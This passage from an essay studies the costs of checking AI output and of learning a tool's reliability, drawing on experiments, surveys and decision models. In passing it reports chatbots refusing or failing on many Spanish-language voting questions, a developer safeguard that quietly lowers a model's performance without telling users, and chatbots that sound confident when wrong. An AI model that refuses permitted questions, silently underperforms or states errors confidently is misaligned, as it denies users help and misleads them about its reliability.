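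The bonus result also supports the cost explanation, but money alone does not explain why people checked. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a check never fails, the 50-cent bonus makes a check worth 10 cents. The workers earned $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking, and the 1-cent bonus pays for about half a second. A worker who cared only about money would have checked almost nothing for the 1-cent bonus, and nothing in the studies that paid no bonus. Yet the people who saw the blue paths got no bonus and rejected every wrong suggestion. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly. A full account of the benefits of checking would have to include these motives, which are as hard to measure as tedium.

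The last study tried to measure the effort itself. Participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find how many credits a person would give up for the explanation. People gave up 18.6 credits more for highlighted paths than for written directions (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8), and 17.0 credits more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones (5.2 to 28.7). In the medium maze, 18.6 credits were worth just under two cents.

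The researchers measured the effort of checking separately instead of assuming it, and found that people paid more for the kind of explanation that had reduced overreliance. Because these people were not the ones in the earlier studies, the results do not show that a person who finds checking more tiresome also checks less.

### How far the maze results reach

The maze studies recorded whether people accepted wrong suggestions, but not whether they checked them. Participants who never looked at the maze were counted as overrelying, as were those who tried to solve it and failed. A larger maze takes more effort to check, but the check is also more likely to fail. Some of the effect of difficulty may therefore come from people checking and missing the error, rather than deciding not to check. The bonus study has less of this problem because its mazes were equally hard whatever the reward.

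The studies are also not fully independent. The researchers had already used data from half the participants in the second study and most of those in the third.

Before the maze studies, the same researchers registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. They stopped both early because they saw no large effect. They concluded that the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy to skim, and many participants did say they had skimmed or searched. That may well be right, but the support for the cost explanation then comes from a task the researchers chose because it allowed large differences in effort. Smaller differences, such as those between one office task and another, may change behaviour much less.

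Most workplace tools also lack explanations like the highlighted paths, which always exposed an error to anyone who followed them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than the task takes to do by hand. The mazes had a single right answer and low stakes. The AI was also wrong one time in five, so participants met errors far more often than a worker whose tool fails once in a thousand uses.

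### What checks cost in practice

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers doing short coding tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Participants spent 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new functionality. The activities specific to using Copilot, which also included waiting for suggestions, writing prompts and editing the results, took 51.5% in total.

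The sessions lasted about 12 minutes on average, and Copilot showed 1,024 suggestions in total. That works out to a little over three seconds of verification per suggestion, but together these checks took up more than a fifth of the session time.

Three seconds is enough for a rough check. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) described checking suggestions by "pattern matching", which meant comparing features such as control structures (loops and branches) with the code they had in mind. Older research found that programmers who see a snippet briefly answer questions about its control flow better than questions about its data or logic. A glance is therefore probably fairly good for detecting code with the wrong structure and poor for detecting code that has the right structure but computes the wrong thing.

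Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before they had finished checking it. Mozannar and colleagues counted 61 times when participants accepted code and put off thinking about it, sometimes because Copilot was supplying a piece of code line by line and they wanted to judge it as a whole. Participants later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Counting every acceptance as unchecked reliance would have overstated how much these programmers relied on the tool.

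The 22.4% figure varied widely between participants, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before. Researchers still cite it, including Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) in *WAYPOINT*, but it describes a 2022 tool that completed lines and functions, while today's coding agents change many files at once. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, suggests that AI has cut the time for writing code more than the time for checking it. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks that they did not, on average, report spending less time on.

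Checking a longer piece of work can take hours. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI models on realistic professional tasks, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses its timings to calculate how much time AI could save. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and an expert took 109 minutes to assess it. If an expert reviews every draft, the process can be at most 3.56 times as fast as the expert working alone, however good the drafts are. If the expert must also redo every failed draft from scratch, it is only 1.12 times as fast.

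Graders took 109 minutes, but a manager might spend more or less time on a draft she meant to use. The GDPval calculation also omits the detection rate and assumes that review is perfect, although *Counting the Bandages* points out that any finite review misses something.

The cost of a check varies widely in these examples. Suppose an expert's time is worth $100 an hour and the tool is 95% reliable. A 109-minute review costs about $180. If it catches 80% of errors, it is worth doing only when an uncaught error would cost more than about $4,500. A three-second glance costs less than ten cents, so even if it catches only 30% of errors, it is worth doing when an error would cost more than about $6. A consultant who glances at every line of code but seldom rereads a whole report may be applying the same standard to both.

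Practitioners seem to reason roughly this way. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who build software about how they review the plans that coding agents draft before changing any code. Participants put more effort into planning when a task was larger, more uncertain or more consequential, and often sent small changes straight to the agent. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. A dependable later check reduces the loss from missing an error now, so it makes sense to put less effort into the earlier one.

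Six of the ten, however, skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Skipping it may still have been reasonable. If the section took two minutes to read, and reading it was certain to reveal the problem, then reading such sections saves time overall only if more than one in 15 contains a problem of that size. To judge that, the practitioner would need to know how often the agent's plans go wrong, and one bad deployment is weak evidence of that.

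## What it costs to learn how reliable a tool is

The bookkeeper could work out whether to check an entry only because she knew how often her tool was wrong. Most users don't know their tool's error rate. They can look for it in what the developer has published or test the tool themselves, but both take far more effort than looking up a single answer.

### Secret designs and long documents

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

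Much of what companies keep secret would not help the bookkeeper. Even with a full list of a model's training data, she would not know how often it misclassifies an expense. The gaps in what companies publish about testing matter more to her. They usually release test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions will probably do better on the test than in use.

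Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. Perhaps business customers press harder for information because they use a tool more often and so gain more from knowing its error rate, but the index is not enough to confirm that.

Even published information may take too long to read. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a 319-page system card, a technical report on how a developer tested a model and what safeguards it added. Even a reviewer who regularly reads system cards skipped parts of this one, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. At two minutes a page, the bookkeeper would need more than ten hours to read it, which would cost her about $640 if she values her time at $60 an hour. She would still have to find out how the model does on her own clients'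 expenses.

Some users who skipped pages would have missed an important limit on the model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it has limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) two days after publishing it, correcting several errors and noting that the previous version had described only the initial form of these safeguards.

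Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for adding a safeguard that lowers performance without explicitly telling users. It also finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test systems, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. Similar practices are common at other leading developers, and Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Even a patient reader would therefore often have to take the developer's word for the results.

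### Error rates that vary and go out of date

A tool can be much more reliable on one kind of question than on another, and similar products can differ widely on the same question. The day before the US midterm elections, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported on a study of seven AI products that answer voters' questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study.

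Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

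A voter could not have seen these differences from the answers. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and a wrong date looks the same as a right one. Voters also had no easy way to learn about the differences beforehand. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. An ordinary voter has little chance of settling whether a test reflects what the public uses when a developer and a research team can disagree about it.

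Measured error rates also depend on what the researchers ask and what they count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In Gardner's study, which used other questions and a different set of products, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Someone who had read both studies would still not know how far to trust the answer to her own question. If she asked in Spanish, she would also need separate figures, because 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, although she would at least know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

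What a user learns about a tool may soon be out of date. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. New versions are usually better overall, but not at everything. According to Simula, Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective than earlier models at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads. So a user cannot assume that a new version will do at least as well as the old one did on a test.

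### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a user tests a tool herself to show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. If its error rate were exactly 1%, the probability that it would get *n* randomly chosen cases all right would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. So if the tool gets all 299 right, she can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

Quality Digest (2017) describes a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so 300 clean cases support a claim of 99% reliability. Quality Digest also gives the exact formula,

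n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the reliability she wants to show. At 95% confidence, it gives these numbers:

| Reliability to show | Cases needed, all of them right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A good tool can easily fail this test. One with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has an almost 80% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. To allow for one error, she has to plan for 473 cases.

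The test also assumes that whoever marks the answers catches every error. ASTM (2009), a standard for samples that contain no failures, lets the tester adjust for marking mistakes only when the tester has a good idea of how often they happen. If the marker misses one error in five, finding no errors in 299 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%, and she needs 373 such cases to show that it is below 1%. The cases must also be a fair sample of her own work, or the result may not apply to it.

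She may just want an estimate of how reliable the tool is. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula for how many cases this requires. If she expects an accuracy of 80%, she needs about 246 cases for a margin of error of five percentage points. The number rises with the square of the precision, so a margin of one point needs more than 6,000.

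The formula works poorly in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. If a tool gets 80 out of 80 cases right, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error, but by the rule of three the tool could be wrong nearly 4% of the time. Software is little help to an amateur. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), almost none of the tools for small-scale AI testing quantify uncertainty, and many use another language model to do the marking.

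### What the knowledge is worth

Whether such a test is worthwhile depends on what the user would do differently afterwards. For the bookkeeper, a wrong entry costs $200, and a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. Suppose she thinks a new tool is equally likely to be 99% or 90% reliable. These are her average losses per entry:

| Policy | If the tool is 99% reliable | If it is 90% reliable | Average |
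|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $2.00 | $20.00 | $11.00 |
| Check everything | $10.40 | $14.00 | $12.20 |
| Find out which it is, then choose | $2.00 | $14.00 | $8.00 |

If she doesn't know which tool she has, she should accept every answer, which loses her $11 an entry. If she knew, she would accept the better tool's answers and check the worse tool's, and would lose $8 an entry on average. Knowing which tool she has is therefore worth $3 an entry.

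Suppose she pays an expert $50 a case to work out the correct answers to 80 old entries, and compares them with the tool's. The test costs $4,000, so it pays for itself only after about 1,333 entries. She needs far fewer than 299 cases because the two possible error rates are far apart. In 80 cases, the better tool would make 0.8 errors on average and the worse tool eight. If she concludes that she has the better tool when she finds three errors or fewer, and the worse one otherwise, she will be right about 98% of the time. Allowing for the occasional wrong conclusion raises the break-even point to about 1,400 entries.

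Updates make the test a worse investment. The card for Fable 5's successor came out twelve weeks, or about 60 working days, after Fable 5's own. If the bookkeeper's tool changed that quickly, she would have to process more than 22 entries a day to recover her $4,000 before the next update. Splitting the cost with other users would help a lot.

The value of a test also depends on what she already believes. If she is 90% sure that she has the better tool, knowing for certain is worth only 60 cents an entry, and the test pays for itself after about 6,700 entries. So someone who already trusts a tool has less reason to test it, even if her trust is misplaced.

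### Learning from ordinary work

The bookkeeper can learn how reliable the tool is by checking entries she has to process anyway, so she does not need a separate test. This weakens what has so far looked like a strong case for rational ignorance.

Checking an entry costs her $12.20 on average, and accepting it unchecked costs $11. A check costs her only $1.20 more than accepting the entry because it also prevents errors in real work. Eighty checks add $96 on average, compared with $4,000 for the separate test. They distinguish the two tools almost as well, giving the right verdict about 97% of the time, even though the checks miss one error in five. She would recover the $96 within about 35 further entries.

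She doesn't need to decide the number of checks in advance. If her first check finds an error, the odds become ten to one that she has the worse tool, and she should keep checking. The odds are nearly ten to one that she has the better tool if her first 30 checks find no errors, and she can then start to check less often. After a major update, she can start over.

Even a single check can be worth making for what the user learns from it. It finds an error only 4.4% of the time, but when it does, she saves an average of $4.69 on each later entry by checking that entry too. The first check therefore repays its $1.20 cost if she has at least six more entries to process. On these numbers, never checking is hard to justify for a long-term user. Her best policy is to check a lot early and stop later if the tool proves reliable.

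Checking live work would cost more for someone who trusted the tool more at the start. If she were 90% sure that she had the better tool, the check would cost her $6.96 instead of $1.20, and she would need many more entries left to process to justify it.

Learning on the job also works badly when errors are hard to recognise. If the bookkeeper's checks caught fewer than half of the errors, checking would not be worth $10 even with the 90% tool. She would accept everything whichever tool she had, so knowing which one it was would help her only if she could switch to another tool or do the work by hand.

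It is reasonable not to know how reliable a tool is mainly if you use it rarely or can't recognise its errors. For example, a voter who asks a chatbot a single question about a registration deadline doesn't need to know the chatbot's error rate. She can check the answer on an official election website in a minute or two, and not knowing the error rate doesn't excuse her from doing so.

### What people use instead

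People who don't know a tool's reliability often judge it by something easier to see, such as a well-known brand, a confident style or the name of a newspaper among the sources. Relying on such a cue is sensible if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, but useless if it accompanies both equally often.

In interviews at Northwestern University with 20 people who get news from AI tools, participants described scanning the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking the links. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that some called this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI that cited it. The inference fails if the AI has misread its source, and researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found chatbots misattributing quotes and making up links. Twenty people are too few to show how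 common the habit is.

The same people knew the answers were imperfect but considered the convenience worth it for most purposes. They said they still went to authoritative outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. This is close to what the cost explanation predicts, although the evidence is self-reported.

A confident style is a poor guide to accuracy. The Tow Center found that chatbots may sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) likewise note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that invented answers can be as fluent and coherent as accurate ones.

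Brand may be more informative, since accuracy in Gardner's study depended heavily on the product. But a voter would have had to know each brand's record on voting questions specifically. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a general index of AI models. Weeks earlier, Claude had given wrong or outdated answers to a third of the study's voting questions. The study may well have tested a different version, and a general ranking may be a fair guide to many tasks, but it would have misled voters about how well Claude answered voting questions.

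The organisation that offers a tool can also make it seem more credible. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to what they call organisation-backed AI advisers, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They warn that an organisation may post a notice that its AI makes mistakes while advertising it as reliable or already vetted, which encourages customers to assume the answers have been checked. Few studies have tested such advisers in real use, so it is still unclear how much difference the organisation's name makes.

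### A market for lemons

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, sellers of good products may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in 1970 about used cars, calling the bad ones "lemons". Suppose a good AI tool is worth $27 to a buyer, a bad one is worth $4.50, and half the tools on sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $15.75. If a good tool costs $18 to supply, its maker loses money at that price and stops selling it. Buyers then realise that only bad tools remain, and the price falls to $4.50.

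AI products only partly fit this story. The seller of a used car usually knows what is wrong with it, but an AI developer may not know how often its model misclassifies one bookkeeper's expenses. Customers can also switch after a bad experience. Still, developers know more than their customers about how their models perform in testing, and they have a reason to publish the favorable results.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the argument in an experiment with 330 online participants. Each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, they could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. People working alone could expect to be right about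 55% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants were not told how many.

Some groups saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. The label was useful but incomplete, because every good system had a high rating and so did a third of the lemons. When six of the ten systems were lemons, choosing one at random gave a 45% chance of a right answer, which was worse than working alone. Choosing among those with high ratings raised the chance to 65%.

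Participants without labels learned surprisingly little, although they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They handed over too few decisions when lemons were rare and too many when lemons were common, and their estimates of the number of lemons did not significantly improve. But the researchers replaced the systems after every decision, so nobody could get to know a particular one. A bookkeeper who uses the same tool for months has a better chance to learn how reliable it is.

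The labels did not change how often people used AI, but people chose better systems. When three of the ten systems were lemons, people with labels earned 36.4 more coins per block of ten decisions, and when six were lemons, they earned 23.8 more. A right answer paid 30 coins, so each gain was roughly one extra right answer per block. When nine were lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the four highly rated systems were lemons in that case, and many people still used the AI when the sensible choice was to ignore it altogether.

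Another 30 participants saw everything they needed to identify the one good system in each set of ten. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although the system was right 90% of the time, and lost 147 coins on average as a result. They only had to move the mouse to see the information, so information costs cannot explain this underreliance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

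*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), an earlier set of experiments, offers some support for the first suggestion. The researchers told participants that a decision aid was 70% accurate and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. Participants ignored the aid on easy items, where most scored about 95% alone, and relied on it for hard ones, where they scored about 52%. People may benefit little from knowing a tool's accuracy if they do not know how accurate they are without it.

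### Whether people read disclosures

The accuracy labels worked because participants looked at them, which people rarely do with longer disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did left too soon to have read much of it.

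People often skip or skim privacy policies. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. When given the option, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it should have taken about half an hour. Nearly all the students overlooked a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

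People who skip a licence agreement probably save time, since they could seldom change its terms and may have no better product to turn to. Even fewer of a model's users are likely to read a 319-page system card.

Shorter disclosures work better. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve and drew customers to the cleaner ones. A diner can read a grade on the way in and easily eat somewhere else. The labels Erlei and colleagues used in their own study had an advantage that few product labels have, though, because participants had to complete a tutorial and answer questions about it before they started.

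A warning has to be informative as well as short. Most chatbots carry a warning that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one trial, medical students who saw such a warning followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. The warning is no more specific than Sullivan & Cromwell's "trust nothing", and most users presumably already know that the tool can make mistakes.

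Descriptions of where a tool tends to fail seem more promising. In one study in the review, they helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. When the bookkeeper used the 95% tool that did badly on unusual entries, knowing to check only those saved her $4,400 over 1,000 entries, or $4.40 each. Knowing whether the new tool was 99% or 90% reliable overall was worth $3. The comparison is rough because the tools differ, but a short note on where a tool fails may be worth more to her than an accurate average.

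## How advice changes what people look up for themselves

In many jobs, people see a tool's answer before they have done any research of their own, and the answer affects how much research they then do. A clinician who sees a reassuring risk score may not order a blood test that she would otherwise have ordered, and she may not think of this as skipping a check.

Economists study such choices with models of rational inattention, in which learning is costly and people choose what to learn about and how much. The simple checking rule, by contrast, offered only one check at a fixed cost.

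### Beliefs, advice, research and action

The clinician starts with a probability for each condition her patient might have. She receives the advice, which takes her no effort, and updates those probabilities. She then chooses how much time and attention to spend finding out more, and acts on her final beliefs.

The usual way to price the research is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

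H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A person's entropy measures her uncertainty. It is zero when she is certain and highest when every state is equally likely. Research costs λ (lambda) per unit of entropy she expects it to remove. Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent, and she wants to end up 90% sure one way or the other. Her entropy has to fall from 0.693 to 0.325, so the research costs 0.368λ. If advice has already made her 80% sure, getting to 90% costs only 0.175λ.

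In these models, decision quality (economists call it gross utility) is the average payoff of the action a person finally takes. She tries to maximise her net result, which is decision quality minus the effort she spends on research. Advice can therefore make her decisions worse but still leave her better off if it saves her enough effort.

### Two possible states

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies this framework to a person who must answer a yes-or-no question. A machine gives her accurate but incomplete information. A negative reading means the correct answer is certainly no, and a positive reading makes yes more likely.

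Suppose 15% of patients have a disease, a correct diagnosis is worth 1, and λ is 0.5. The machine correctly clears 70% of patients and flags the other 30%, half of whom are ill. The model's formulas then give these results:

| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 88.1% | 96.4% |
| Missed disease | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| False alarms | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Average cost of her research | 0.029 | 0.049 |

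She makes far fewer mistakes overall but raises more false alarms. She also works about 70% harder, because she is much less certain about the flagged patients than she was about the average patient. So advice can increase the research people do for themselves.

In this model, advice never lowers decision quality. Whenever the clinician does any research, she stops at the same level of confidence, e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)), which is 88.1% here. If advice leaves her less sure than that, she does research until she reaches that level. If advice leaves her surer, she does no research and is right more than 88.1% of the time.

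*Does AI Help or Harm?*, by Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), extends the guarantee to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs, and to a broad family of research costs that includes entropy. It also shows that the guarantee can fail with three states.

### How good advice can stop a useful search

In the main example, a patient is in one of three conditions. With probability 0.3 she is low-risk, and treatment helps a little (worth 1). With probability 0.6 she has a condition that makes treatment harmful (worth −3). With probability 0.1 she is severely ill, and treatment is worth 3. Not treating is always worth 0, and λ is 1.

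If the clinician had to decide without doing any research, treating would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2 on average, so she would treat nobody. Research is worthwhile, however, and with it she treats about 23% of patients. Now suppose an AI tool identifies severe cases perfectly but cannot tell the other two conditions apart. The table applies the paper's probabilities to 1,000 patients.

| Condition | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Benefit without AI | Benefit with AI |
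|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | 9 | 0 | −26 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 | 257 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 228 | 100 | 364 | 300 |

The tool makes no mistakes, yet patients as a group are 17.6% worse off. Severely ill patients do better, and nobody gets a harmful treatment, but the 133 low-risk patients whom the clinician used to find and treat no longer get treatment.

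She stops doing her own research because the tool already finds the severe cases, which were worth 3 each and were her best reason to look. She can still gain 1 for each low-risk patient she identifies, but she risks losing 3 whenever she mistakes a harmful case for a low-risk one. The research is no longer quite worth the effort, though she would do some again if it took about 7% less.

Her research had taken effort equivalent to 244 units of benefit, and she now spends none. Her net result rises from 120 to 300, so she is right to stop if her effort counts as much as the patients' benefit. Chen and colleagues focus on decision quality because the burden of research often falls on the person who does it, and others cannot easily observe it.

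Free advice never reduces the net result when research costs follow entropy, but Chen and colleagues give an example with a different cost measure in which advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and the net result by 21.1%. The cost of a test depends on what a person believes before she runs it. In their example, the same tests cost more on average after the advice than before it, and she cannot forget the advice to bring the cost back down.

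### Attention drawn to the wrong place

Advice can also do harm when people still look for information themselves. In another example from the paper, a triage worker sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine category. A correct answer is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. Without advice, she ignores the routine category and divides her attention among the serious ones. In 80% of cases, the AI tool indicates that the case is somewhat more likely to be routine than she thought. She then calls most of these cases routine and puts less effort into looking for serious ones.

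Decision quality falls only slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57, or about 0.6%. Research is also so expensive in this example that she was mostly guessing to begin with; perfect sorting would score 14.5. The example shows that such harm is possible but gives little reason to think it is large.

When the task is to name the correct category and research costs are based on entropy, advice never lowers decision quality if all categories matter equally or if there are only three. Boyacı and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls in a three-state version of their model where every right answer is worth the same. These results don't apply to the treatment example because the clinician has only two actions for three conditions.

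More informative advice does not always help, either. Chen and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, which always yields 3, and two risky ones, each of which yields 6 in the state that suits it and loses 12 in the opposite state. Advice that removes about a fifth of the decision-maker's uncertainty lowers decision quality from 5.36 to 4.42. Half the time, it leaves her less sure than before which risky action is right. Finding out would then take too much research, so she usually chooses the safe action. Perfect information would raise decision quality to 5.72. As advice improves from useless to perfect, decisions can therefore get worse over part of the range, because the advice discourages research that it is not yet good enough to replace.

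### When advice is easier to understand

So far we have assumed that the clinician understands the advice without effort. Chen and colleagues also consider a person who has to make an effort to interpret it, as the clinician might with a long report full of statistics. A clearer report would seem bound to help her.

In one numerical example, a decision maker who gets no advice has a decision quality of 3.71. If interpreting advice is free, she reads all of it and does less research of her own, and decision quality drops to 3.47. If interpreting it costs enough, she leaves it unread and does as much research as she would without it, so decision quality is again 3.71. Decision quality is lowest, at 3.45, when the cost is low but positive and she takes in only part of the advice but still lets it replace her own research.

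The highlighted paths in the maze studies made it easier to check whether the AI's suggestion was right. In this example, the advice becomes easier to absorb, but finding out anything else takes as much effort as before. A clear summary at the top of an AI report may have the same effect if the evidence behind it stays hard to examine.

### People who search less but still trust themselves too much

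These models describe what a rational person would do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal and colleagues, reports a fact-checking experiment that shows how people actually behave. The August 2026 version adds results for a newer AI model.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants saw these estimates and could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and giving more accurate probability estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

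Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. The figures are close only because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they gave it too little weight and did worse than if they had followed it.

Yet they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. It seems odd that people would rely on the AI enough to stop searching but then not follow its estimate.

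The explanation is that participants decide separately how much evidence to gather and how much weight to give it. A confident AI estimate led them to gather less evidence, but they overestimated the strength of what they had. Suppose a statement is initially as likely to be true as false, the AI's estimate is 4 to 1 that it is true, and a participant's own evidence points 3 to 1 the other way. Combined correctly, these give odds of 4 to 3 that the statement is true, or a 57% chance. In a simple model that the researchers fitted to the data, people in effect raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6. The participant would therefore put the chance that the statement is true at 34% and call it false.

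Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants were especially overconfident when they had not used outside sources. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their use of the AI's estimate would raise it by only 0.1.

Information costs explain the reduced effort well. Showing people the AI's estimate cut their average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, but the evidence they gathered would still, on its own, have led to the right verdict almost as often (0.1 points less). Most of the research they skipped apparently added little. For statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, however, the drop in accuracy was 2.7 points. Information costs do not explain the overconfidence, because people could have correctly weighed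 the evidence they had without looking up anything more.

Professionals may err differently from amateurs. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues found that the radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

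Judging whether a statement is true or false is a two-state problem, and advice helped, consistent with the models. The models have more trouble explaining Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who judged applications less accurately with the better AI. If an application can only be suitable or unsuitable, more informative advice should not have made rational recruiters less accurate. Either judging an application involves more than two states, or the recruiters reduced their effort more than was rational.

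### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues used results from the first stage to work out how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, and then decided whether the AI or a person should judge each statement. The AI decides alone when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, because people are less accurate than the AI in those ranges. For the rest, people see the AI's estimate and decide. In the second stage, the researchers tested this policy and several others on 2,000 new participants.

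| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last two policies are statistically indistinguishable. Dividing up the statements helped, but showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added almost nothing, since an estimate near 50% gives them little information. Automation also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

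A rational person who knew how reliable the AI was would be at least as accurate as the AI, so taking away the cases where the AI is confident could not improve her accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore arises because people make mistakes in weighing evidence. Saving time would be valuable even if they made no mistakes.

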